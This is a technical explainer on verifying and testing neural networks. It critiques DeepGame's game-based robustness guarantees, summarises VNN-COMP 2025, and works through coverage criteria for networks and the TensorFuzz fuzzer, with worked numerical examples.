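*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) redefines both quantities. It uses the correct distance from the centre of a cell to its corners, $\frac{1}{2}(n\tau^k)^{1/k}$ under $L_k$, which is $n\tau/2$ under $L_1$, $\sqrt{n}\,\tau/2$ under $L_2$ and $\tau/2$ under $L_\infty$. It also replaces the gap $\ell$ with a margin $g(x')$, the network's confidence in its answer for $x'$ minus its confidence in the runner-up, measured only at grid images. A grid image rarely falls exactly on a class boundary, so the margin is normally positive.

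Moving away from $x'$ by a distance $\delta$ can lower the confidence in the winning class by at most $h_{N(x')}\delta$ and raise the confidence in a rival $c$ by at most $h_c\delta$, where each class has its own Lipschitz constant. The class therefore can't change within a distance of

$$\frac{g(x')}{\max_{c}\,(h_{N(x')} + h_c)}.$$

The proof requires this safe distance to be at least as large as the distance to the centre of a cell, for every grid image in the region. With a margin of 0.1 and constants of 2, the safe distance is $0.1/4 = 0.025$. Under $L_2$, the centre of a cell is $14\tau$ away on a 784-pixel digit, so $\tau$ can be at most about 0.0018. That is still only about half the spacing between the levels in an image file, but a network could at least meet this condition.

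This very nearly repairs the argument that no adversarial examples exist. An image close to the edge of the region may have its nearest grid image just outside the region, which the search has not checked, but searching slightly beyond $d$ fixes this.

Wu and colleagues also claim that when the game finds its nearest adversarial grid image, the true nearest adversarial example is at most half a cell diagonal closer. This guarantee can never apply under $L_1$ or $L_2$. Suppose two grid images in the region are one step apart, one labelled 4 and the other 9. The condition requires each to have a safe ball of radius $14\tau$ (under $L_2$), but they are only $\tau$ apart, so each would be inside the other's safe ball. The condition can therefore hold only when every grid image in the region has the same label, in which case there is no adversarial grid image to find.

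The Lipschitz constants must also be estimated. Wu and colleagues describe their approach as "mainly 'black-box'" because the search needs only these constants. They name several tools for estimating the constants, such as CROWN, and acknowledge that at least some of these tools need the network's full architecture and parameters. A loose constant is easy to compute, but an estimate 100 times too high makes the radius of every safe ball 100 times too small.

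### Two games: maximum safe radius and feature robustness

DeepGame drops the random player and swaps the roles. Player II now always tries to reach the closest adversarial example, and player I either helps or resists.

When player I helps, the value of the game is the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image, which estimates the maximum safe radius. When player I resists, the value is what Wu and colleagues call *feature robustness*, which is how far away player I can keep the nearest adversarial example by choosing which part of the image player II may change. Feature robustness requires features that don't overlap, so DeepGame divides the pixels into separate blocks, using either SIFT or a grey-box method that ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output.

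Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat, divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. If an attacker can choose pixels from the whole picture, changing two is enough to fool the network, so the maximum safe radius is 2 under $L_0$. Within a single feature, it takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. Feature robustness is the largest of these, 5. An attacker who can change four pixels will succeed if free to choose them from the whole picture but will fail if confined to the grass. With seven changes, the attacker succeeds in any of the four areas.

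In this simplified version of the game, player I picks one feature and keeps it throughout. In the full definition, player I can choose a new feature every turn. The experiments also compute a bound for each feature separately and take the largest.

### Bounds from above and below

Both games are too large to solve exactly, so DeepGame computes an upper and a lower bound for each and tries to narrow the gap between them. A tester can stop at any time and keep the bounds reached so far.

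Monte Carlo tree search finds the upper bounds on the maximum safe radius. Each position now stores the best example found beneath it, so more searching can never make the bound worse. Wu and colleagues also changed the score that guides the search. In the original game, the average reward on large photographs was so small that the exploration bonus outweighed it. DeepGame instead uses the limit $d$ divided by the average distance. With a limit of 150 changes, a move that averages 113 changes scores 1.33 before the bonus and one that averages 143 scores 1.05, a large enough difference to affect which move the search chooses.

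DeepGame uses A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to compute a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. For each partly changed image, A* adds the distance from the original to a guess at the remaining distance to the nearest adversarial example. It always continues from the image with the lowest total. The guess comes from the safe distance in the last formula. If the guess never exceeds the true remaining distance, it is *admissible*, and the first adversarial example that A* reaches is the nearest one on the grid. The lower bound rises whenever A* has searched all the images up to some number of steps without finding an adversarial example.

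The estimate of the remaining distance works as intended under $L_1$, where one step in each of two pixels gives a distance of $2\tau$. Under $L_2$, the same two steps give only about $1.41\tau$, so adding the estimate to the distance so far can exceed the true total. Wu and colleagues nevertheless reported their maximum safe radius bounds for a digit in $L_2$.

For feature robustness, the lower bound comes from alpha-beta pruning, a method also used in chess programs. Suppose the program has established that player I can keep adversarial examples at least 0.5 away by choosing the grass. It then searches the sky and finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3. Player I would never choose the sky, so the program stops searching it without checking whether player II could find a closer one there.

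### How close the bounds came

On an MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound on the maximum safe radius was 2.84 under $L_2$ after a few iterations, and the lower bound was 0.012. The bounds moved towards each other, which Wu and colleagues present as convergence, but a tester still cannot tell from them whether this digit is safe against changes of size 0.5, or even 0.05.

Even the 0.012 applies only to grid images, because A* checks no others. To extend the result to all images, the tester must confirm that the margin is large enough at every grid image and subtract the distance to the centre of a cell, $14\tau$ for this digit. The result is positive only if $\tau$ is below about 0.0009, and the paper gives no step size for this run. The Lipschitz constants also provide a lower bound without any search. If the network is 98% confident in "4" and 1% confident in the runner-up, and both constants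 are 2, no adversarial example exists within $0.97/4 \approx 0.24$ of the original. Wu and colleagues don't report this bound, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

The lower bound rises slowly because the number of grid images grows quickly with distance. There are up to 1,568 grid images one step away from a 784-pixel digit, 1.2 million two steps away and about 640 million three steps away. With a step of 0.1, checking all of these would rule out adversarial grid images only up to an $L_1$ distance of 0.3. An A* iteration took minutes at first and sometimes hours as the tree grew. Wu and colleagues also repeated the test on the same digit, letting the search change more of its features each time and keeping the number of iterations fixed for each algorithm. The gap between the bounds widened as the number of pixels increased.

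The feature robustness test used a CIFAR10 photograph of a ship, divided into ten features. Over three iterations, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then 1.75 under $L_2$, so an attacker allowed a change larger than 1.75 could fool the network by altering any one of the ten features. The lower bound was around 0.5 (the paper gives 0.48 in one place and 0.56 in another). The gap between the bounds is much narrower than for the digit, perhaps because changing a single value was enough to fool the network in three of the features, so those needed little searching.

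Monte Carlo tree search found no adversarial example in at least one feature of a 70 km/h speed-limit sign image from a German traffic-sign dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that player I had won and that a robust feature exists. That follows only if the search covered every possible change to that feature, and they don't say that it did.

### The ten-minute comparison

DeepGame can also serve as a plain attack. Wu and colleagues ran it against five other tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR10, leaving out images that the network already misclassified and allowing up to ten minutes. L0-TRE is the method from the 2018 global robustness paper that had beaten SafeCV on digits, and DLV is the layer-by-layer verifier from 2017. Distances are average numbers of changed pixels on both datasets, which avoids the earlier confusion between pixels and colour values:

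| Tool | MNIST distance | MNIST seconds | CIFAR10 distance | CIFAR10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame found the closest examples on MNIST and came second to L0-TRE on CIFAR10. This is a big improvement on SafeCV, the original game, whose average on digits was about twice the 14.1 in its own paper. (The networks differ, so those two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

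I don't think this result is evidence for the version of the game with guarantees, though, because DeepGame used neither Monte Carlo tree search nor admissible A* here.

The search used A* with a deliberately inflated heuristic, which finds adversarial examples sooner but no longer guarantees the lower bound. It measured distance in $L_0$, which the proofs don't cover, and each move changed a pixel by the full range from 0 to 1.

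The settings may also have favored DeepGame. It searched only within 30 pixels of the original, so its average could not exceed 30. The averages cover only the adversarial examples each tool produced. If DeepGame failed on the hardest images, its average excludes them, and the paper gives no success rates. Wu and colleagues also limited Carlini-Wagner to 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found closer examples.

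### Why stopping early proves nothing

The original proof depends entirely on exploring the whole game. The estimate of $1000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, positions for small images counts the same image many times, because 20 changes can be made in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ different orders. Without these duplicates, there are still roughly $4 \times 10^{41}$ different images. Checking a billion per second would take about $10^{25}$ years.

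In practice, every search on a whole image stops early, and the tester can't tell whether it has missed a closer adversarial example. If one grid image in a billion is adversarial and the program tries a million grid images at random, it will miss every adversarial one 99.9% of the time. Tree search does better than random choice if the saliency distribution points to the right pixels, and worse if it doesn't.

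### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Other methods have made much more progress on proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a contest with 25 sets of problems, 16 in the regular track and 9 in an extended one. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and lose 150 for a wrong one.

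The winner was α,β-CROWN, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. These tools get further than the game because one calculation can cover more images than the game could visit in the lifetime of the universe. α,β-CROWN takes a whole region of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, limits on what the network can output anywhere in that region. If the right class scores highest even in the worst case, the proof is finished. If the limits are too loose to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each.

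The ACAS Xu problems show how much verification has improved. These networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each has 300 neurons, the size that Reluplex could handle in 2017. Proofs on them originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each. Other problems involved image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but a network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any tool could prove much about it. The vision transformers were far smaller, with at most 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60%, and the properties allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255.

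Verifiers can have bugs too. Kaulen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hidden where they are hard to find with standard attacks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these properties is almost certainly wrong.

None of the seven ranked tools is described as using a two-player game or Monte Carlo tree search. The most similar is SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and samples inputs spread evenly through the region. It came last, and its developer labels its "no counterexample" answers as high-confidence but unsound. The winning tool was developed from CROWN, which Wu and colleagues had suggested as a source of Lipschitz constants for DeepGame. VNN-COMP scheduled the next contest for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (*7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, 2026).

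## What does it mean to cover a neural network's behaviour?

A tester who can't check every image has to decide when a set of tests is varied enough. For ordinary programs, testers usually judge this by code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests have run. Fuzzers also use coverage to decide which mutated inputs to keep. Neither use carries over directly to neural networks, so since 2017 researchers have proposed dozens of substitutes, most based on the values inside the network.

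### Why code coverage doesn't help

The code that runs a network is mostly a fixed series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every value. It may contain many branches, but Odena and Goodfellow point out that many of these depend on the size of a matrix, which doesn't change from one input to the next. The program therefore runs much the same lines and branches for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a lorry, but with different numbers.

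In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured line coverage on 15 networks that classified digits, photographs, PDF files or Android apps, or steered a car. Ten random test inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15, and most networks needed only one. A tester who stopped at full line coverage would therefore have learned almost nothing about the network.

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

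Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a layer, and its output on an input $x$ is a number, $a_n(x)$, called its activation. The neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input. If $H$ is the set of neurons and $T$ the set of test inputs,

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{|\{n\in H : a_n(x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|H|}.$$

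(The formula printed in the paper has "for all" inputs where this one has "for some". That must be a slip, since adding tests could then only lower coverage. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the criterion with "there exists".)

Suppose a layer has four neurons, which output (0.9, 0, 0.2, 0) on one input and (0, 0.4, 0.7, 0) on another. With a threshold of 0.25, the first input covers neuron 1 and the second covers neurons 2 and 3. Neither input covers neuron 4, so coverage is 3/4.

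DeepXplore, the tool built around this measure, uses it to generate tests. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and it starts from a seed that they all put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated, then changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x,c)-\lambda_1F_j(x,c)+\lambda_2a_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x,c)$ is network $k$'s confidence in $c$. The first two terms push network $j$ away from the class while the others stay with it, and the last term pushes the neuron towards its threshold. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. The tool follows the gradient until the networks disagree, at which point at least one of them must be wrong. So the networks serve as each other's oracle, and nobody has to label the new image.

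From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 such disagreements. In one, a driving network correctly turned left on a photograph but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The method can't find a mistake that all the networks share, and it has difficulty finding disagreements between nearly identical networks. It found none within 1,000 steps for two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image.

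To test whether the neuron term helped, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on digits with and without it, three times each. With the term, neuron coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the tool found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements, but the diversity of the generated images rose by 7 to 30%. Diversity here meant the average $L_1$ distance from a generated image to its seed, so images that all moved the same way would score as high as images that moved equally far in different ways.

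### Dividing up each neuron's range

A neuron that reaches 0.3 and one that reaches 0.9 count equally under a threshold of 0.25. DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues published in 2018, makes finer distinctions. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. *k-multisection coverage* cuts this range into $k$ equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

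$$\text{multisection coverage}=\frac{1}{k|H|}\sum_{n\in H}\big|\{i : a_n(x)\text{ falls in section } i \text{ for some } x\in T\}\big|.$$

In the example, suppose that every neuron ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and cut that range into four:

| Neuron | First input | Second input | Over 0.25? | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | yes | 4th and 1st |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | yes | 1st and 2nd |
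| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | yes | 1st and 3rd |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | no | 1st |

The tests reach 7 of the 16 sections, so multisection coverage is 7/16. Each input can reach only one section per neuron, so full coverage needs at least $k$ inputs.

The definition isn't quite settled. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) counts a neuron as covered only when the tests have reached all of its sections. By that rule, the example scores 0 out of 4.

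*Neuron boundary coverage* looks outside the training range. If the tests push $U$ neurons above their recorded maximum and $L$ neurons below their recorded minimum,

$$\text{boundary coverage}=\frac{U+L}{2|H|}.$$

Boundary coverage is 0/8 in the example because no activation leaves the range from 0 to 1. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so it can't go below a recorded minimum of 0. If every neuron is a ReLU with a recorded minimum of 0, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage avoids this problem by counting only neurons that exceed their recorded maximum.

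DeepGauge also includes two criteria that rank the neurons within a layer. Top-$k$ neuron coverage counts the neurons that have ever been among the $k$ most active in their layer, and the pattern version counts the different sets of most active neurons. In the example with $k=1$, neurons 1 and 3 are each the most active on some input, which gives two covered neurons out of four and two patterns.

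### Twenty-five images

High neuron coverage proved very easy to achieve. According to Odena and Goodfellow, Sun and colleagues showed that 25 randomly chosen MNIST test images brought coverage close to 100% for a digit classifier. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports reaching 100% with only two images on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier whose neurons activate on most inputs.

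Yet Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through a LeNet-1 and reached only 57.7% neuron coverage, probably because of the threshold they chose. For this measurement they set it at 0.75 and, where necessary, rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, so a neuron had to be among the stronger ones in its layer to count. Depending on the threshold, the same kind of network can therefore look fully tested after two images or little more than half tested after 10,000.

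The 25-image result is to be expected if each neuron counts separately. On LeNet-5, a larger digit classifier, Pei and colleagues found that an average image activated about 84 of 268 neurons, or 31%. If each neuron activated on a random 31% of images, the chance that none of 25 images would activate a given neuron would be about 1 in 10,000. Some real neurons activate much less often than others, but a few dozen varied images will still activate most of them.

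Neuron coverage initially increases with the variety of the test images. Two images of different digits shared about 46 active neurons and together activated roughly 121, while two images of the same digit shared about 74 and together activated roughly 94. Pei and colleagues take this as evidence that neuron coverage reflects how many of the network's learned rules a test set has used. But coverage soon reaches its maximum, after which new images cannot increase it.

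Neuron coverage doesn't measure how neurons combine. Pei and colleagues themselves imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both strongly active. A picture of a red car and one of an ordinary face would cover both neurons without testing the network on a red nose. Odena and Goodfellow make the same objection to boundary coverage, which also treats neurons independently. Multisection coverage takes more inputs to achieve, but it doesn't measure combinations either.

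Testing every combination isn't practical either. A network with 268 neurons, each either on or off, has up to $2^{268}$, or about $5\times10^{80}$, activation patterns. Sun and colleagues describe a criterion called *safety coverage*, which would require a test for each pattern that can occur, as computationally intractable. They trace the idea to the paper by Wicker and colleagues that introduced the game. The later criteria are meant to capture some of the relations between neurons without enumerating all the patterns.

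### One neuron's effect on another

Aviation software guidance already has a criterion for combinations, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Take a program that acts when $(a>3 \text{ or } b=0)$ and $c\neq4$. This is one decision made from three conditions. Running it once with each outcome could leave a faulty condition unnoticed. MC/DC also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough here:

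| $a>3$ | $b=0$ | $c\neq4$ | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |

The first two rows differ only in $a>3$, the first and third only in $b=0$, and the last two only in $c\neq4$.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. A neuron's sign, $s$, is positive when its ReLU passes the value on unchanged and negative when the ReLU replaces it with zero. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ give *sign-sign coverage* of neuron $i$ in layer $k$ and neuron $j$ in layer $k+1$ if

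$$s_{k,i}(x)\neq s_{k,i}(x'),\qquad s_{k,l}(x)=s_{k,l}(x')\ \text{for all } l\neq i,\qquad s_{k+1,j}(x)\neq s_{k+1,j}(x').$$

To cover a pair of neurons, neuron $i$ must flip sign between two inputs while the rest of its layer keeps the same signs, and neuron $j$ in the next layer must flip as well. The score is the share of neuron pairs that the tests cover. This is much more demanding than neuron coverage, because two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each contain 200 neurons but 10,000 pairs. Any neuron that flips was active on one of the two inputs, so a test set that covers all of a neuron's pairs also covers the neuron itself.

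Three related criteria also consider changes in value. In *sign-value* coverage, neuron $i$ flips and neuron $j$ changes greatly without flipping. In *value-sign* coverage, neuron $j$ flips but no neuron in the first layer does. In *value-value* coverage, nothing flips, but neuron $j$ changes greatly. The tester must decide how large a change has to be to count. Sun and colleagues used a factor of two for sign-value coverage and five for value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices are experimental.

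The definition is meant to show that neuron $i$ affects neuron $j$ independently, but it doesn't guarantee this. In one of Sun and colleagues' illustrations, a decision neuron computes $2A-7B+C$ from three condition neurons. The first input gives $A=0.4$ and $B=C=0$, so the result is 0.8. The second gives $A=0$, $B=2$ and $C=0$, so the result is −14. Only $A$ changes sign, because the definition counts $B$'s exact zero as positive, so the two inputs cover $A$ and the decision neuron. But $B$ alone pushes the result below zero. If only $A$ had changed, the result would have been 0, which also counts as positive, and the decision neuron would not have changed sign. Sun and colleagues say they chose these inputs for simplicity and that their algorithms find better pairs. Those algorithms look for two inputs that are close together, which should limit how much the other neurons change, but the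 definition doesn't require the inputs to be close.

Random testing rarely produces such pairs, so Sun and colleagues calculate them. Once the signs of all the neurons are fixed, a ReLU network becomes a linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver can look for the closest second input that gives the required signs. On ten small digit classifiers, the method reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage. To save time, the tester can check only the ten strongest connections into each decision neuron, which gave similar coverage.

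A large network has too many neurons to consider individually, so *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the criteria to feature maps, the groups of neurons in an image classifier that detect the same feature in different parts of the picture. Odena and Goodfellow argue more broadly that the criteria treat ReLU as a special case, depend on the network being a neat stack of layers, and have no obvious extension to attention, the central mechanism in transformers.

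### Surprise and spread

Another group of criteria compares whole test inputs with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced *surprise coverage* in 2019. Guo and colleagues report that the three argued that a good test set should range from inputs much like the training data to inputs very unlike it. The tester records the activations from one or more layers as a list of numbers, $\alpha(x)$, and calculates how unusual that list is compared with those from the training data.

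The likelihood form estimates how densely the training inputs cluster around $\alpha(x)$. It places a small bump, or kernel $K$, on each of $m$ stored training inputs $x_i$ and takes the negative logarithm of the average height at $\alpha(x)$:

$$\text{surprise}(x)=-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big)\Big).$$

An estimated density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

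The Mahalanobis form replaces the stored inputs with a summary, the average $\mu_c$ of the training activations for the input's class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how they spread:

$$\text{surprise}(x)=\sqrt{(\alpha(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\alpha(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

This distance takes account of how widely a class's training inputs spread in each direction. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between them. An input 0.5 from the average has a surprise of 0.5 if it differs along the first direction, but 5 if it differs along the second, because training inputs hardly vary in that direction.

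In both forms, the tester divides a range of surprise values into equal buckets and reports the share that the tests have filled. With ten buckets from 0 to 10, the two inputs above fill two buckets, so surprise coverage is 20%. The tester has to choose where the range ends. Reducing each input to one number loses a lot of information. A blurred digit and an upside-down one might land in the same bucket for unrelated reasons, and the second would then add no coverage.

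*Latent space class dispersion* is a more recent criterion of this kind. It measures how widely the test inputs of a class spread out in the network's latent space, meaning the activations of a late layer. One simple measure of such spread, for the test inputs $T_c$ of class $c$, is their average distance from the class's centre:

$$\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{x\in T_c}\|\alpha(x)-\mu_c\|_2.$$

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used it alongside surprise coverage to guide a fuzzer in *FuzzInsight*. They note that it relies mainly on class centres, whereas the Mahalanobis form also needs a covariance matrix. With ten classes and a latent vector of 100 numbers, the centres contain 1,000 numbers and one shared covariance matrix adds 10,000. A density estimate that keeps the latent vectors of all 60,000 MNIST training images stores 6 million numbers.

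### How the neurons in a layer vary together

NeuraL Coverage, a criterion from 2023, needs no thresholds or sections. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the tester measures how much each neuron's activation varies across the tests and how each pair of neurons in a layer varies together. If $a(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations and $\bar a$ its average over the test set, this information forms the covariance matrix

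$$C=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)^{\mathsf T}.$$

In the four-neuron example, the variance is about 0.20 for neuron 1, 0.04 for neuron 2 and zero for neuron 4. The covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is negative (−0.09) because one was active when the other wasn't.

A third input that gives (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0) activates neurons 1 and 2 together for the first time. Neuron coverage stays at 3/4 and multisection coverage at 7/16, because each value falls in a section that an earlier input had reached. The covariance of neurons 1 and 2 changes from −0.09 to −0.04, so the matrix reflects combinations that the earlier criteria miss. However, every nonzero entry in the matrix has moved closer to zero. If larger entries mean more coverage, this new combination reduces coverage. One input has far less influence in a large test set, but the example shows that an input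 can produce new behaviour without increasing the spread.

The score also has no maximum, so a tester can say that one test set scores higher than another, but can't express either set's coverage as a percentage.

### What a tester needs for each criterion

None of these scores requires the network's weights or gradients, although DeepXplore and the tools of Sun and colleagues use them to generate inputs. The criteria differ in which activations the tester must read and what the tester must store:

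| Criterion | Activations needed | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Every neuron | Which neurons have passed the threshold |
| Multisection coverage | Every neuron | Training minimum and maximum per neuron; sections reached |
| Boundary coverage | Every neuron | Training minimum and maximum per neuron; limits crossed |
| Sign-sign coverage | Signs in adjacent layers | Signs for each test input; neuron pairs covered |
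| Surprise, likelihood form | Chosen layers | Density estimate from training data; buckets filled |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis form | Chosen layers | Class centres and covariance matrix; buckets filled |
| Latent space class dispersion | A late layer | Class centres |
| NeuraL Coverage | Every neuron in each measured layer | A covariance matrix per layer |

Papers label these levels of access differently. Guo and colleagues use "white-box" only for criteria that use weights or gradients, so everything in the table is grey-box by their definition. Vekariya and colleagues call a criterion white-box if it monitors individual neurons, and grey-box if it needs only a late layer's output.

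### How researchers group the criteria now

Guo and colleagues' survey of 89 papers published up to April 2025 lists 79 criteria. By its definitions, 73.4% are grey-box, 13.9% white-box and 12.7% black-box.

For feedforward networks, in which information passes from layer to layer without loops, the survey also groups the grey-box and white-box criteria by the part of the network they measure. Path-wise criteria, which follow activity across several layers, are the largest group at 35.4%. Neuron-wise criteria, such as multisection coverage, make up 33.3%. Layer-wise criteria make up 27.1% and include NeuraL Coverage and TensorFuzz's rule, which compares a new set of activations with its nearest stored neighbour. The remaining 4.2% are connection-wise and measure the links between neurons, for instance by testing whether one neuron's activation causes another's. The boundaries between these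 groups are loose. For example, the survey counts sign-sign coverage as path-wise, although it concerns pairs of neurons in adjacent layers.

Some black-box criteria compress the input images into a few learned features and count the combinations of those features that the tests include. Others check that the tests represent every class or include inputs on which the network's confidence is low.

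The survey lists ten criteria for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The same layer runs at every step, so a criterion designed for a stack of different layers doesn't measure how the state changes. DeepStellar groups similar hidden states and counts the groups, and the moves between them, that the tests have visited. Another ten criteria are for networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions. Several of these adapt multisection coverage to the situations the network meets and the actions it takes. For networks that control machines, a tester can also check whether a neuron stays active for a set length of time.

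The survey lists only one criterion for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. This criterion, Mask Neuron Coverage, divides the ranges of values seen in training into equal sections, much as DeepGauge does, but it does so for the representations of words and the attention between pairs of words. It ignores the words and pairs that matter least. The survey found that researchers rarely apply coverage-guided testing to generative models. In the survey, a criterion is task-agnostic if it works for both classification and regression (predicting a number).

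## How does a coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks work?

A fuzzer uses its coverage criterion to decide whether to keep each mutated input for further mutation. TensorFuzz keeps an input if the network's activations on it are far from all the activations stored so far. DeepHunter mutates a picture with changes that should preserve its meaning, instead of the random noise TensorFuzz uses. DeepSmartFuzzer treats the choice of mutations as a two-player game and searches it with Monte Carlo tree search.

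### TensorFuzz's loop

TensorFuzz tests networks built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. An ordinary fuzzer may feed a program any string of bytes, but Odena and Goodfellow restrict theirs to inputs that the network could really receive. An image must have the right size and pixel range, and a text may contain only characters that occur in the training data. The fuzzer starts with at least one such seed in its corpus and repeats five steps:

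1. The *input chooser* picks an input from the corpus.
2. The *mutator* changes it at random.
3. The network runs on the result, and TensorFuzz reads out some of its activations, along with any other values that the tester needs to recognise a failure.
4. The *coverage analyser* compares the activations with the stored ones. If they are new, the input joins the corpus.
5. The *objective function* checks the other values. If they show a failure, the fuzzer reports the input.

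The last two checks are independent. The fuzzer adds a correctly classified digit to the corpus if its activations are new, and it reports a failure that closely resembles earlier inputs without adding it to the corpus. It can therefore move towards a failure through harmless inputs, much as an ordinary fuzzer keeps a string that starts with F on its way to finding FUZZ.

The tester writes the objective function, which might flag an output that contains NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0) or a digit that two versions of a network classify differently.

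For images, the mutator adds white noise (a separate random amount for every pixel) and then clips the pixels to the valid range. The tester sets the strength of the noise. The noise builds up because the fuzzer mutates inputs that are themselves mutants. If each mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total noise after 16 mutations has a standard deviation of about 0.4 (ignoring the clipping), and the digit may be hard to read. TensorFuzz therefore has a second mutator that limits the $L_\infty$ distance from the original seed, regardless of the number of mutations. For text, the mutator deletes, inserts or replaces one random character.

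Graphics processors are efficient only when they handle many inputs at once, so TensorFuzz mutates and checks inputs in batches. Some networks give slightly different results when they run twice on the same input, because the processor adds numbers in a different order or the network contains a random operation. Odena and Goodfellow accept this variation, so the corpus holds an input twice if it looks new both times.

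### Which seed comes next

The simplest input chooser gives every member of the corpus the same chance. Odena and Goodfellow found that this worked acceptably, but they settled on a faster rule that prefers recent additions. At time $t$, the probability of choosing seed $k$, which joined the corpus at time $t_k$, is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{t_k-t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j-t}}.$$

Suppose three seeds joined at times 1, 2 and 3, and it is now time 3. Their weights are $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1}$ and 1, or 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Dividing each by the total of 1.503 gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

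The rule is based on the idea that an input that has just reached new behaviour is a good place to look for more, and that this advantage fades as the fuzzer explores around it. But the rule makes the advantage fade very quickly. If one seed joins the corpus per unit of time, then in a long run the newest seed gets 63% of the tries and the newest five together get 99.3%. A seed that is 20 units old has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the fuzzer almost never picks it.

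How much this matters depends on the unit of time, which the preprint doesn't state. If a unit is one pass through the loop, the fuzzer follows a single line of descent and hardly ever returns to the other seeds. If a unit is an hour, a short run chooses almost evenly among the seeds.

### When is an activation vector new?

The coverage analyser could treat any activation vector that differs from the stored ones as new. Almost every mutation would then count, because adding noise to an image nearly always changes some activation slightly. TensorFuzz instead finds the nearest stored vector and keeps the input only if the distance to it is greater than a threshold $L$:

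$$\min_{s\in S}\|\alpha(x)-s\|_2>L,$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the activation vector for the input $x$ and $S$ is the set of stored vectors.

Suppose $L=1$ and the fuzzer has stored the vectors (0, 0) and (3, 4) for a layer with two neurons. A new input that gives (0.6, 0.8) is 1 from (0, 0), which isn't greater than $L$, so the fuzzer discards it. An input that gives (0, 2) is 2 from (0, 0) and about 3.6 from (3, 4), so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. After that, an input that gives (0, 2.5) isn't new, because it is only 0.5 from (0, 2).

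Under this rule, unlike neuron coverage, a new combination of familiar activations can count as new coverage. Suppose the "nose" and "red" neurons in Pei and colleagues' clown example output (1, 0) for an ordinary face, (0, 1) for a red car and (1, 1) for the clown. The clown's vector is at distance 1 from each of the other two, so TensorFuzz keeps the clown if $L$ is 0.5.

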